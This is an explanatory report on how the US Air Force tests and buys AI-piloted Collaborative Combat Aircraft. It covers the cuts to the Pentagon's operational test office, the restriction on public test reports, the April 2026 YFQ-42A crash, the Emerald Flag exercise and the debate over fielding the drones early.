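In 2023 a National Academies committee found that the air force had no service-wide group of AI experts and no standard way to measure how well people and AI systems work together. The air force had recently appointed a chief of AI testing, but that officer lacked the authority to change practice across the service, so the committee recommended appointing a general or senior civilian with wider powers. It concluded that the air force could not at that time incorporate AI successfully. These findings describe the air force before the manual and guidebooks that testers use today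 were available.

CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made more specific recommendations:

- Contracts should require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to test, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI".
- Operators should work with developers from the start, when mistakes are cheapest to fix.
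- Policy offices should work with engineers to turn principles such as "equitable" into measures that testers can use, and testers should share case studies.
- The Pentagon should give developers and testers common simulation tools that somebody has validated.
- Safety policies for tests should recognise that an uncrewed aircraft puts fewer human lives at risk.

The disclosure rule would help testers of an AI pilot choose their methods. Common simulators would make agents easier to compare, but everyone using them would share their errors. The advice on safety policy fits a drone flying alone over an empty range much better than one flying beside crewed fighters.

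### The Pentagon's operational test office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) sits above the services' own testers. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed, made it independent by law, and required it to report to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress. An outside judge needs powers like these, but since May 2025 the office has had far fewer people to use them.

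That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes him as saying that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

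Descriptions of the cut range from "more than 50%" to about three quarters, partly because they are based on counts of different things. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A defence official had earlier counted 82 civilians on the staff.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Remaining staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they did not know. The sudden end of a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. By January 2026, the office had partly recovered, with 45 civilian posts. GAO lists 14 posts in air warfare, the area most relevant to AI pilots, before the order, four just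 after it and six in January.

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some removals were routine because the programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. A larger concern is the Pentagon's fast-track route for new weapons, which bypasses some usual steps. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts in February 2026. Staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid legally required tests. These totals do not show whether the office oversees the Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

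In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), members of Congress called the cuts reckless and asked Hegseth to reverse them. They said the department had given no analysis to justify the reorganisation. GAO did not identify any faulty weapon that reached troops because of the cuts. Much of its evidence about their effects came from staff who had lost colleagues, although the figures for posts and programmes do not depend on opinion.

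The office is still legally independent. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting director wrote that the office had maintained its objectivity and independence. He also planned to use data from contractors and developmental testers, and to reduce or even remove the barriers between kinds of testing. This could save many flights, and learned agents already blur those barriers. But an independent evaluator who relies on a developer's data has to check how the developer collected it, and a small staff may not have the time or expertise to do that.

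Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. On 30 July 2026, the office's new director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of unclassified annual reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine details from the reports into profiles of American weaknesses. In Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an analyst at Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, objects that Congress will have less information for its decisions about weapons.

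The security argument has some merit for future reports but is weak for old ones. Any adversary could have copied those years ago, and POGO, a group that monitors the government, has published its own archive of them.

### Buying uncrewed fighters while testing continues

In June 2026, the air force awarded General Atomics and Anduril production contracts for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. ExecutiveGov reports that the air force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032 and an eventual fleet of 1,000. Stassis (2026), in *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight*, says the 2032 goal was announced a few weeks before 6 October, which was after the contracts were awarded.

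The July live-fire test, the F-22 demonstration in October and the YFQ-42A's missile shot at a digital target were among the most relevant tests, and all took place after the air force had committed to production. Officials therefore chose to buy with less evidence than they have now. A contract for early batches does not mean that they think testing is complete, and they can change later batches.

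The latest annual test report could not have contributed much, because it covers the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025, only weeks after the YFQ-42A's first flight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* counts 18 major air force programmes in it, four of them munitions. The next edition could cover the much busier flying of 2026, but most outsiders won't be able to read it unless the Pentagon lifts its restriction.

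In July 2026, staff from the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center, the air force's independent tester, watched an operational unit refuel, load and relaunch YFQ-44As during an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), they collected data through a rapid operational-testing process. This provides useful evidence about whether a unit can keep the aircraft flying, but much less about the software's decisions in combat.

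#### The April crash

The clearest public example of a serious failure in the programme is the YFQ-42A crash of April 2026. The manufacturer, General Atomics, traced the crash to a weight and balance error in the autopilot. The company's president told Aviation Week that the fault was in a new high-performance autopilot developed for the prototype. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that flights resumed after safety reviews and software changes.

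Nothing in these accounts suggests that a learned agent caused the crash. The crash is still relevant to the decision about an agent, because a mission depends on all the aircraft's software. It also shows why testers should repeat flights when the load changes, since adding or firing a missile alters the aircraft's weight and balance.

Geekweek's *Katastrofa drona przyszłości. YFQ-42A spadł z nieba tuż po starcie* reported at the time that the air force was taking part in the investigation. No air force accident report appears to be public, so the explanation of the crash comes from the manufacturer. An independent report could establish whether earlier tests should have found the error and whether anyone had checked the rest of the autopilot for similar ones. The production contract followed within three months of the crash.

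#### Emerald Flag

Emerald Flag, an exercise planned for December 2026 in Florida, should be the most demanding test so far. Brigadier General Timothy Helfrich, who runs the air force's fighter programmes, said both types of drone would fly with various crewed fighters, according to Defense Daily's *USAF Plans Participation of Early CCA Production Aircraft In Emerald Flag*. Two drones of each type had arrived by early December, according to UA.News' *US Air Force drones head to first large-scale exercise in Florida*, which relays reporting by The War Zone.

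Trevithick (2026) reports in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* that this is the first large-force exercise for these two types. Another uncrewed jet, Boeing's MQ-28, had already flown in a large Pacific exercise that began in June, according to AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise*.

La Opinión's *Estados Unidos pondrá a prueba sus drones de combate autónomos* (2026) describes a plan that covers the whole sequence of an attack: finding a threat, sharing its track, confirming that it is a valid target, assigning an aircraft to attack it, and completing the engagement with human authorisation where required. If each of the five steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence succeeds only about 77% of the time. Testers should therefore score every step, including whether anyone assigned an attack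 on the wrong aircraft, because a count of completed attacks would not show where the others failed.

A large exercise is good for finding problems that appear only when many aircraft share data and radio channels, but it is a poor way to measure how often they occur. Four drones will fly a limited number of sorties, and commanders may change the scenario for reasons unrelated to the test. The drones may also be prototypes, since UA.News gives them the prototypes' "YFQ" designation, although Helfrich planned to use early production jets. If they are, the results will apply to production aircraft only as far as the two share software, sensors and handling.

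No results were public at the start of December. The most useful results would be the number of attacks attempted, the errors at each step, the orders that operators cancelled and the times when protection systems intervened.

### Fielding early or finishing the tests first

Hegseth argues for moving quickly by saying that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Acquisition risk is the risk of mistakes in developing and buying a weapon, and he weighs it against the danger of delay, as he did in his order on drone defences. General Ken Wilsbach, the air force's chief of staff, made a similar case for the drones after the F-22 demonstration, saying the service must "test often, learn fast".

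Early use can also produce better tests. Fighter pilots will give orders that engineers didn't anticipate, and mechanics will find out which panels are hard to open in the rain. According to Defence Industry Europe, the air force's approach is to bring new capabilities into operational use while still developing them. Some of GAO's own findings support this approach. In December 2025, GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for most major weapons largely left out early tester involvement, repeated cycles of testing and regular user feedback.

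The argument for completing tests before putting the aircraft into service is that early use is a poor way to find and fix some kinds of failure. A software fault affects every jet running the same version, so a bigger fleet means more aircraft to ground or repair. Rare failures may not appear until the fleet has flown thousands of missions, and the first might be an attack on a friendly aircraft. Users may never notice subtler faults. If an agent consistently chooses slightly worse targets than a pilot would, nobody will learn this from routine flying without a planned comparison.

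The two approaches are compatible if the air force gives permission one task at a time. Squadrons could start with unarmed patrols and mock combat, where mistakes are easier to see and protection systems can contain most of them. The air force would permit real attacks only after independent tests of how the AI pilot identifies targets and handles cancelled orders and lost communication links. After a software update, it would suspend only the permissions whose supporting evidence the update had weakened.

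This arrangement works only if commanders can still withdraw a permission. That is fairly easy while four drones are taking part in an exercise, but it will be much harder once the air force has hundreds of them and its war plans depend on their missiles.
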